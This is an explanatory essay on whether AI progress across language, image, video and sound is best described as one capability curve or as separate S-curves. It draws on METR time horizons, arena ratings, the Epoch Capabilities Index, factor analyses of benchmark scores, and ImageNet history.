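# Is AI progress a single curve or a bundle of separate S-curves across language, image, video and sound?

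## What a curve of AI progress shows

Researchers usually draw progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as a curve, with dates along the bottom and some measure of ability up the side. Forecasters extend the curve to estimate when AI will reach a given level. Current systems work with text, images, video, speech and music, which are called modalities. People who study the field disagree about whether one curve can represent progress in all of them.

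Language models and image generators both improved over roughly the same years, but measurements of their progress don't show on their own whether one process produced both improvements. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, had even odds of completing a software task that takes a professional about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had even odds on tasks of about 4 hours 49 minutes by late 2025. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, where the public votes between pairs of pictures, the highest-rated model from 2022, Stable Diffusion 2.1, had 548 points in September 2026, and Google's Nano Banana Pro, from November 2025, had 1100. With that gap, the newer model would win about 96 votes in 100 against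 the older one. Task length rose about seventyfold and has no upper limit, while a share of votes can't exceed 100%.

On the single-curve view, one underlying capability trend drives progress in every modality, and the modalities differ mainly in how far along they are. On the separate-curves view, each modality is a separate technology with its own S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. On the successive-curves view, each technique has its own S-curve, and a series of these curves can look like steady growth when each starts as the previous one slows.

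### The logistic curve

The standard mathematical form of an S-curve is the logistic function. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, use it to model the history of AI. For growth that starts from zero it reads:

L(t) = A / (1 + exp(-(t - M) / W))

Here L(t) is the level at time t, and A is the ceiling. M is the midpoint, or inflection point, the date when the level reaches half of A and is rising fastest. W sets the width of the curve, with the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling taking about 4.4 times W. Jin and colleagues divide the curve into four stages, each about 1.8 times W long. The level rises from roughly 3% to 14% of the ceiling during emergence, to 50% during growth, to 86% during maturity and to 97% during saturation.

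Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 added to it hardly matters, and the formula reduces to A × exp((t - M) / W). This is exponential growth with a doubling time of 0.69 times W. With W set to one year, we can compare that exponential with two logistic curves that initially follow it. One has a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint in year 6, and the other has a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint a little after year 8.

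| Year | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 4.74 | 4.95 | 4.98 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 26.9 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| 6 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 8 | 88 | 425 | 739 |

In year 3 the three values are within about 5% of one another, although one curve levels off at 100, one levels off at 1,000 and one has no limit. For any choice of A, M and W, the exponential reaches twice the height of the lower logistic only at the midpoint, which here is year 6. Measurements of AI are much rougher than 5%. METR reports that its error bars have historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction. A long series of models helps because some of the errors cancel, but the early part of the series gives almost no information about the ceiling.

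METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not fit logistic curves to its time-horizon data because it has seen no slowdown, and with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) did fit a logistic curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and put its midpoint in June 2025, though they accept that the data alone cannot rule out either exponential or logistic growth.

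### Capability, test scores and adoption

People use the word S-curve for at least three different things, and evidence about one of them often turns up in arguments about another.

The first is a technology's capability, such as how densely engineers can pack transistors on a chip. Jin and colleagues include transistor density among the logistic fits they cite. When such a curve flattens, the technology has met a physical or practical limit, or people have stopped paying to improve it.

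The second is the score on a bounded test. A percentage cannot exceed 100, so a curve of scores must eventually flatten even if AI keeps improving. *The Shape of the Thing*, an essay by the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, drew exponential curves through the scores on four tests, and *Large language models are not improving exponentially* is a reply to it. One of the four was GDPval, which compares AI output with that of human experts on knowledge work. Mollick's curve for it doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% in early March, so it would pass 100% around 21 April, which is impossible. The reply is right that exponential curves do not belong on such charts, but it also counts the flattening scores as evidence that AI itself is improving less quickly, which is a separate claim. Scores can also flatten because of test saturation, when a test has little room left to register improvement.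 On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models had gone from about 12% to about 94%, which left only about six percentage points to gain.

The third kind of curve shows adoption. Jin and colleagues cite work by Arnulf Gruebler in which canals, railways, motorways and airlines all spread along logistic curves. The ceiling is the number of people or places that could use the technology. A technology can keep spreading after its designers stop improving it, or improve for years while few people use it. Jin and colleagues count well-known AI systems and research papers by year, so their curves record how much work researchers put into AI. This doesn't fit neatly into any one of these kinds of curve, but it is closer to adoption than to capability. If the number of papers published each year levelled off, the systems' abilities might or might not level off too.

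### Four yardsticks

Most AI tests measure the percentage of tasks solved. Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem*, calls the typical test a grab-bag because its designers chose which tasks to include and how to weight them. Her example, FrontierMath, held 300 mathematics problems, so a model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more. The same gain could mean that the model has become much better at mathematics or that it has picked up one skill needed for 60 similar problems.

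METR's time horizon has more natural units. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined likewise. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model usually finishes much sooner than a person would. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

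The current suite has 228 tasks, nearly all of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of these have no usable measured time and rely on an expert's estimate instead. Horizon estimates are imprecise at the top of the range. The estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work, and METR found it 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

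*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on 39 tests into one number.

Picture, video and sound generators have few right answers to score, so the usual yardstick for them is an arena. The procedure, as *Image Generators in the Arena* sets it out for Artificial Analysis, is to pick two models at random, give both the same prompt and ask users which picture fits it better. The voters do not know which model made which picture. From the votes the arena computes Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess, in which the gap d between two ratings translates into the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win:

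share = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

Two models with equal scores should each win 50% of head-to-head votes, while a model with a 242-point lead should win about 80%. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had roughly that lead in April, when it topped the Arena leaderboard by more than 240 points, the widest margin in that board's history. In September, on Artificial Analysis's separate arena, the same model led Google's Nano Banana 2 by only 47 points (1171 to 1124), which implies it would win about 57% of votes between the two.

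The ratings have no fixed zero. In June Artificial Analysis rated GPT Image 2 at 1339 and Nano Banana 2 at 1255. By September both had lost more than 130 points, probably because the arena had reset its scale rather than because the pictures had got worse. The September board lists one model, FLUX.2 [dev], at exactly 1000 with no margin of error, which suggests a reset. Ratings can be compared only between models on the same board at the same date, and even the gap between these two had shrunk, from 84 points to 47.

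### Why the steps are not equal

In *General capability* (August 2026), the essayist Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, meaning a scale on which equal steps represent equal increases. A thermometer has such a scale, because going from 20 to 30 degrees is the same increase as going from 30 to 40. Lewis points out that words such as "exponential" and "levelling off" presuppose an interval scale, because they compare the size of one step with the size of the next.

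His argument concerns two inferences people make to get from a score to what they care about. The first is from the score to the trait that the test measures, such as a tendency to answer mathematics questions correctly. The second is from that trait to being good at mathematics. Even if both inferences are loose, the model with the higher score is probably better. But to judge how much better it is, both would have to hold almost as exactly as physical laws. A pupil with 6 marks out of 10 has 50% more marks than a pupil with 4, but nobody would call the first pupil 50% better at mathematics.

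Each measure has a different limitation. Arena ratings are a true scale of winning chances, but winning chances don't measure how much better one model is than another. A chess program that never lost to a human would have an infinite rating lead on such a scale, but it would not be infinitely better at chess. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* records that the ECI's units are set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The spacing of the models in between depends on a curve that Epoch AI assumes.

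Time horizon is a harder case because it has a real zero and real units, and Vaintrob lists it among the measures she is more relaxed about. Lewis responds by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, which METR's later figures put at 293 and 719 minutes. If every extra minute were an equal step in capability, that 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. He argues that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. Each additional 6% or so of METR's tasks that a model can solve then doubles its horizon, so a steady rise in the score becomes an exponential rise in minutes.

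Lewis finds only a loose link between horizons and useful work, though one could argue that doubling the horizon doubles the useful work because labour is paid by the hour. While horizons grew from about one hour to about five during 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of programmers using AI went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speedup of about 20%, though the second result has many caveats.

Plotting the horizon on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height, removes the absurdity about Opus 4.6, but equal steps on the axis are still not equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time, and found that for AI systems it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both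 are tenfold increases. Their result is better supported than Lewis's thesis but narrower, since difficulty rises almost evenly over the rest of the range and they do not challenge the exponential growth in METR's record.

A claim that AI progress is exponential or levelling off is always about a particular capability measured on a particular scale. The table below follows an imaginary series of models whose time horizon quadruples at every step. It gives each model's score on a test of one-hour tasks and on a test of sixteen-hour tasks, assuming that each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on any task by 2.7.

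| Time horizon | Doublings so far | Test of 1-hour tasks | Test of 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 88% | 12% |
| 16 hours | 6 | 98% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 8 | 99.8% | 88% |

These models improve exponentially when measured in hours, which is a straight line when measured in doublings. Their scores on the easier test have flattened out by the fourth row, just as their scores on the harder one are rising fastest. If the easier test measured writing and the harder one measured video, the chart would seem to show a mature technology and a young one, each on its own S-curve. It would not show the single steady trend that produced both curves, and two technologies with separate ceilings could produce the same chart.

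## The case for a single curve

Epoch AI built its capabilities index because most tests are too hard for older models and soon become too easy for newer ones, so no single test can measure a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind the index, gives an example of each problem. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much stronger. On WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right.

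Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test, which uses varied problems to estimate one broad ability that helps with all of them. It wants the index to do the same for AI models, and accepts that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good at its speciality. On this view, a model has one level of general capability that determines most of its test scores, and the best way to chart progress is to plot that level over time.

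Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, argues for one curve in *Straight lines on graphs*. He agrees that AI systems are remarkable at some things and unimpressive at others, but he starts by assuming that all their abilities improve at a similar pace, doubling every three to seven months. Writing quality or research taste may be far behind competitive programming today but improving just as fast. Becker doesn't "literally think this is true", but he considers it a helpful assumption to start from. He cites METR's comparison of time horizons in different kinds of work, and his experience that people's own guesses about AI usually turn out worse than extending the trend line.

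Becker's argument relies on a weaker assumption than Epoch AI's. If abilities improve along parallel lines, a forecaster can use one curve for all of them, shifted by the right number of months for each, even if no general ability connects them.

Becker also suggests, very informally, why progress might have a common pace. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict a huge and varied body of text, which he thinks raises all its abilities together. In the next stage, post-training, companies improve the model on particular kinds of problem, which is expensive enough that they have to choose among them. Most skills would then improve at the general pace, and the few that companies had paid to train would improve faster. Becker suspects that the tasks METR measures increasingly resemble the ones companies train on. If so, METR's trend is steeper than the trend for a more representative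 set of tasks would be.

### How the index works

Ho and colleagues give each AI model a single number for its capability, C. Each test gets two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope a. A formula then predicts the model's score on the test:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(-a × (C - D)))

This is the logistic function again, with a ceiling of 100% and capability in place of time. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how fast scores rise around that point. It is steep if the questions are about equally hard, because a model that can answer one of them can soon answer nearly all of them, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

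Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Few models take every test, so this is only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but overlaps make up for the missing scores. Suppose an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the same medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how far apart the two models are. The old model's score on the easy test and the new model's score on the hard test then place those tests on the same scale. With dozens of tests, the overlaps never match perfectly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

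Predictions depend only on the gap between C and D, so the zero point is arbitrary. The size of a unit is also arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, while Epoch AI fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 in its published index.

The fit uses no data on release dates or computing power, yet when Ho and colleagues plotted the best models' capabilities against their release dates, they found a roughly straight line, rising 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). On the published scale that is about 13 to 16 points a year, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which is within Becker's range. However, the line's straightness depends on the logistic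 formula that Epoch AI assumes.

### Two S-curves from one straight line

Suppose that capability starts at 115 and rises by 15 points a year. Two tests each have a slope of 0.2 per point, one with a difficulty of 130 and the other with a difficulty of 145. The formula gives these scores for the best model at each date:

| Year | Capability | Score on the test with difficulty 130 | Score on the test with difficulty 145 |
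|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 122.5 | 18% | 1% |
| 1 | 130 | 50% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 137.5 | 82% | 18% |
| 2 | 145 | 95% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 152.5 | 99% | 82% |
| 3 | 160 | 99.8% | 95% |

Each test produces an S-curve that climbs from 10% to 90% in about 18 months. The second curve is exactly a year behind the first because models need a year to gain the extra 15 points. If the harder test had a slope of 0.1, its curve would climb more slowly, taking nearly three years. A single steady trend can produce both curves, as with the one-hour and sixteen-hour tests earlier, so staggered S-curves don't by themselves show that separate technologies are involved.

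The formula can still be tested, because it requires any model that scores 82% on the easier test to score 18% on the harder one, regardless of who built it or when. If the tests drew on separate technologies, a company could be ahead in one and behind in the other, and a model's score on the first test would be a poor guide to its score on the second. The useful evidence is therefore how individual models depart from the formula, which a chart of record scores doesn't show.

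### How closely real tests agree

Real models' scores are fairly close to the formula's predictions. On tests with more than 25 scores, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation, rising to 81% on tests with more than 40. Some of the prediction errors differ by company. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a multimodal test, where Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on multimodal tasks.

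Epoch AI has also checked whether different tests rank models in the same order. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Across pairs of 17 tests, each pair with at least five models in common, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different ones. (Epoch AI's notes on the analysis count 15 tests and swap the last two figures, probably by mistake.) A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank in programming nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the analysis compared subjects, not modalities.

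Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a principal-component analysis on the index's data. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The first component captured about half the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly even, as we would expect if it measured general capability. The second was barely larger than random data would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at carrying out long tasks by operating software, but weak on the hardest part of FrontierMath and on VideoMME and VPCT, which test understanding of videos and of physical scenes. Burnham named this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

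Two visual tests are at one end of this component, so the largest departure from a single capability in Epoch AI's data is related to modality. But the component doesn't cleanly separate language from vision. OSUniverse, a test at the agentic end, also requires vision because models have to operate a computer through its graphical interface.

Epoch AI supplements the general index with separate ones for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These use the same scale as the general index, so a model that scores 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics tests as we would expect from a model that scores 160 overall.

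The four-axis version of the ECI departs further from a single number. Its builders wanted to compare models with people, and one axis can't accommodate both. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and do little better than guess on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. In the extended version each model has four abilities, each test has a weight for each ability, and a strong ability can compensate for a weak one. The builders named the resulting axes after the tests that depend on them most:

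- **Fluid intelligence** covers abstract puzzles, mainly the ARC-AGI tests and VPCT.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning** covers GPQA, FrontierMath and questions about chemistry and biology.
- **Agentic capabilities** covers long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test.
- **Legacy QA** covers older question-and-answer tests.

A model with four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than a model with one. The best AI models score above every human group on the science axis, including committees of experts, but human experts still lead on the puzzle axis. That fits Becker's picture of abilities at different levels. Vision didn't form its own axis, because the vision test VPCT grouped with the ARC-AGI puzzles.

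The axes are less certain than their names suggest. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test and test-taker had a score, and the axes changed from run to run until the builders added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the one before. The legacy axis may reflect dates more than skill, because nobody had run the tests most specific to it on models newer than mid-2024.

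### Scores that rise together

Scores that all rise over time will correlate, whatever makes them rise. In a list of mobile phones from 2005 to 2025, the phones with the best cameras would also tend to have the most storage. Image sensors and memory chips are separate technologies, but both improved over those years. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. METR's measurements run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

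Researchers can control for release date by subtracting the score it predicts from each model's actual score and checking whether the remainders still correlate. They can also compare only models released within the same few months. Krakauer (2026) did both in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Among 19 models with scores on the same five tests, the first component captured 90% of the variation, and 77% after Krakauer removed the time trend. The remainders correlated positively for every pair of tests, so a model that scored higher than expected for its release date in mathematics usually did so in programming too.

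Krakauer also compared models within the same period. The first component's share was 92% for seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% for seven from April to September 2024. He takes the fall as a sign that companies had begun to specialise, but seven models per period are very few for that conclusion. With so few, the first component's share would exceed about 58% one time in twenty even if the tests were unrelated. The 77% is well above that, so models of the same period do seem to share a general factor, but the fall from 92% may be due in good part to which models happened to be in each group.

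*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a larger set of newer models, taken from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in July 2026. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve tests, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the tests shared. Removing the effect of release date lowered this to 59.6%, though the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of about 33 points. With or without that adjustment, the data supported only one factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

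Zhu then hid one test at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For the four tests closest to paid work, a plain average of the other scores predicted 77% of the variation, and three factors predicted 81%. That gain disappeared with two of the four statistical methods Zhu tried. Using a single number seems to lose only a little of the real structure in the scores.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) covers 591 models and 12 tests, with data from March 2024. It finds a general factor that accounts for 66% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Age mattered less in this sample, which came from a pool where the median model was 147 days old and the middle half of the ages spanned only 99 days. Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence, since the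 scores may show what models have learned more than how well they handle new problems.

Models of the same age can still differ enormously in size, or the number of adjustable values (parameters) they contain. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. Across 4,395 models and 19 sets of reasoning problems, the average correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 once Kearns allowed for the number of parameters. In his preferred analysis, a factor that had explained 72% of the shared variation split into three substantial ones. But almost the same split occurred when he left size out and corrected only for the S-shape of the scores, so size can't explain the split.

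The single-curve view still holds even if Kearns is right about size. It requires the abilities to share a driver, but whether that driver is a general ability or the scale of the models makes little difference.

The number of factors researchers report depends heavily on which tests they include and their rule for when to stop adding factors. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) settles on four. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found several distinct skills across 60 models and 44 tests; Zhu puts the number at eight. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests, and treats this as a sign that many popular tests measure the same thing. If that is correct, the general factor partly reflects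 what test designers choose to ask. Ho and colleagues say their own collection of tests probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares the alternatives most directly, fitting six structures to the test results of more than 4,000 models. The structure with a separate, unconnected factor for each test matched the correlations worst. The structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each test predicted held-back answers with the smallest error. Hardy and colleagues also found that as models grew, they could improve on one test while getting worse on another, which a single number can't represent. They warn that many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few original models, so the results provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

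### One factor, different speeds

A single factor across models doesn't show that skills improve together over time. Suppose every company's scores rise next year by 20 points in programming and 2 points in translation, with the companies in the same order on both tests. The tests would correlate perfectly in both years, and a factor analysis would find a single factor, yet programming would have improved ten times as fast. Removing the time trend doesn't help, because it discards the progress a forecaster wants to extend.

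The ECI can't show whether different skills improve at the same pace either. If models improve half as fast at one skill as at another, the formula can fit the slower skill's test just as well by halving its slope. A lower slope could also mean that the test's questions are more varied, and the fit can't distinguish the two explanations. The index is therefore better evidence that one number describes a model well than for Becker's assumption of a common pace.

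Burnham describes two possible worlds that would explain why one number works so well. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a company that raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds.

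He regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. The amount companies spend on specialised training data for particular industries might be stronger evidence, though that training could also improve skills it wasn't aimed at. The difference between the two worlds would show if money ran short, because in the contingent world companies have to pay for every improvement on every test, and progress stays general only while they can afford to work on everything.

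### Systems outside the index

None of these studies includes systems that make pictures, videos or music. Epoch AI leaves arena ratings out of the index because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Converting the ratings wouldn't be enough, because the method also needs models that have taken both kinds of test. A system that only produces music can't answer GPQA's science questions or take a mathematics test, so it has no score to connect it to the other models.

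The data include images and video only as inputs for language models to interpret, and even that coverage is limited. Neither VideoMME nor VPCT is among the twelve tests that carry 80% of the weight in Burnham's first component. Zhu left the leaderboard's only multimodal test, MMMU-Pro, out of the main analysis because including it would have cut the sample from 96 to at most 66. Ilić and Gignac had only text-based tests available.

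Missing tests aren't evidence against a single curve, and a supporter could point out that the four-axis index grouped the visual puzzles it covers with other abstract reasoning. But a model can understand pictures well without being able to draw, so this is weak evidence about image generators. Becker's version of the argument could cover image generators more easily, since parallel trend lines don't require a shared test. It would still need a measure of video or music on which a doubling is meaningful, and arena ratings record only how often one system beats another.

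## The case for separate curves, one for each modality

The idea that each technology has its own S-curve comes from management research into why leading companies lose their markets. Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, set it out in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). His chart plots a product's performance against the effort engineers have put into it. Early effort achieves little because the engineers are still learning what works. The same effort then brings larger gains, until the technology nears a physical limit and the gains shrink. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of sailing ships, whose limit was the power of the wind.

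Each technology has its own limit, and a rival technology can have a higher one. Chemical companies made phthalic anhydride, an ingredient in plastics, from naphthalene until progress with that method stopped. A naphthalene molecule has ten carbon atoms and the product has eight, so some of the raw material always goes to waste. Ortho-xylene also has eight carbon atoms, so companies that used it could make further progress.

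Foster plots performance against effort rather than time, so a technology can keep improving steadily over the years while returns to effort fall, as long as spending rises fast enough.

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tested the S-curve theory on disk drives in the early 1990s. He found that companies using the same component technology levelled off at different points. IBM gave up ferrite recording heads early, while Hitachi and Fujitsu kept them and stored data more densely than IBM had. An apparent limit of a technology may therefore reflect one company's difficulty in improving it. Christensen also found that new technologies often start out with customers who want something different. Buyers of portable computers, for example, accepted less capacity in exchange for smaller drives. Two technologies may therefore need different measures of performance on the vertical axis,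 as a music generator and a programming model do.

### Why modalities might have separate curves

To apply the theory to AI, we need reasons why modalities would have different limits or returns to effort. The most obvious reason is training data. Language models learn from text that people wrote for other purposes, and the supply is finite. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimated the usable public stock at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032. Robotics started with very little data, because hardly anyone recorded robot movements before researchers needed them. Open X-Embodiment, a collection that 21 institutions pooled in 2023, held about a million recorded movements. A shortage of data could therefore slow language models while robotics was still gathering enough to speed up.

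Models also learn from different objectives. A language model predicts the next token from a fixed list, so it can give every candidate a probability. Many image generators learn to remove noise added to real pictures. Video is harder to predict because a scene can continue in countless ways, and a model that must choose one set of pixels tends to produce a blurred average. A method that improves one kind of prediction may do little for another.

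Some outputs are much easier to check than others. A computer can run a program against a set of tests in seconds, so a developer can have a model attempt millions of programming problems and reward the attempts that pass. Judging a film clip takes human viewers, or a second model trained to imitate them, and a robot has to carry out its movements in real time. This is a good reason to expect progress at different speeds, but how easy an output is to check depends more on the task than on the modality. Essays and programs are both text, for example, but an essay is as hard to mark as a picture.

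Human perception may set a ceiling for pictures and sound. People can't hear frequencies above about 20 kilohertz, and once listeners can't tell a synthetic voice from a recording, they don't benefit from greater fidelity. Mathematics has no similar limit, because there are always longer proofs that are harder to find. However, perception only limits how real something looks or sounds. A perfectly realistic picture can still show the wrong thing, and getting its content right may depend on the same reasoning that language models need.

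Finally, different customers pay for different modalities. If programming tools earn more than music generators, companies will put more effort into programming tools, and music generation could level off well below its technical limit. This resembles the "contingent" world that Burnham described, in which progress is general only while companies can afford to work on everything. In *The myth of the monolith*, Kerry and Mishra (2025) warn that national AI plans centred on language models can crowd out investment in computer vision, robotics and scientific uses of machine learning.

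In an essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Kerry and Mishra argue that AI is not one thing. They collected more than 20,000 tasks from Papers with Code, a website that tracked the best results on AI tests, and sorted them into domains. They argue that vision systems, control systems and programs that estimate a body's position in three dimensions have little to do with skill in language. They add that most systems for self-driving cars and medical imaging are specialised models.

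The number of tasks shows how varied AI research is, but not whether performance on them improves at different rates. Twenty thousand tasks could all depend on the same few advances, and Kerry and Mishra accept that all the domains share the same basic methods for training neural networks. They also describe generative tools taking over work that specialised systems used to do, such as facial recognition, medical imaging and fraud detection. They think specialised AI still does much of the work behind the general interface. But if general models keep replacing it, the separate curves will merge and the argument will apply less well to future progress.

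### LeCun and the physical world

Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, accepts that language models are very good at writing code. But he argues in Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) that data from cameras, robots and other sensors needs a different approach because it is messier and harder to predict. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he calls language models "completely useless, essentially" for such data and says this is why there are still no domestic robots or cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

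In his talks, LeCun often compares a language model with a child. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the child's eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, that comes to about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. The comparison shows how much information there is outside text, but it counts every byte equally, even though much of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before.

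LeCun wants to build world models, which predict how their surroundings will change after an action and can use those predictions to plan. Brown University (2026) reports that he would train them on images, video, audio and scientific data. To avoid the blurring problem, they would predict a simplified description of what comes next, without details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* gives V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, as an example of the approach. Its developers trained it on over a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan simple grasping movements for robot arms in laboratories that had supplied none of the training data.

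If LeCun is right, language models could approach a ceiling while physical understanding is still near the start of its curve. "Completely useless" is too strong, since language models already answer questions about videos, but that is far from controlling a machine. His position also only partly fits the separate-curves view, because world models would combine several modalities, and he hopes that they will lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". His prediction is as much about one method replacing another as about modalities having separate limits. He has a company to promote, and he told the same audience not to expect results next year.

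### ImageNet

Image recognition is the usual example of a completed curve. From 2010 to 2017 researchers competed in an annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories and then tested them on new pictures. A program could suggest five labels for each picture, and its answer counted as an error if none of them was correct.

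| Year | Winning entry | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% |

AlexNet was a deep neural network, and every later winner used the same general approach. Errors fell by about 39% a year from 2011 to 2015, and by about 21% a year over the next two years. The fact that errors can't fall below zero doesn't explain this slowdown, because each rate is a proportion of the errors that remained. The contest's organisers had measured human error at 5.1%, but that figure came from one person who had practised on the categories. A second person got 12% wrong on a smaller set of images.

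Mistakes in the test explain some of the later slowdown. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. Google's CoCa model reached 91% accuracy in 2022 on the stricter version of the test, which allows one guess. Much of the remaining 9% could therefore be images with wrong labels or with several reasonable ones.

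Harder tests showed that object recognition still had room to improve. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new pictures using the original procedure, and the accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Models that did better on the old pictures generally did better on the new ones too, so the earlier progress was real. Accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet, also from 2019, which used household objects photographed from odd angles and in unusual places, such as a chair lying on its back.

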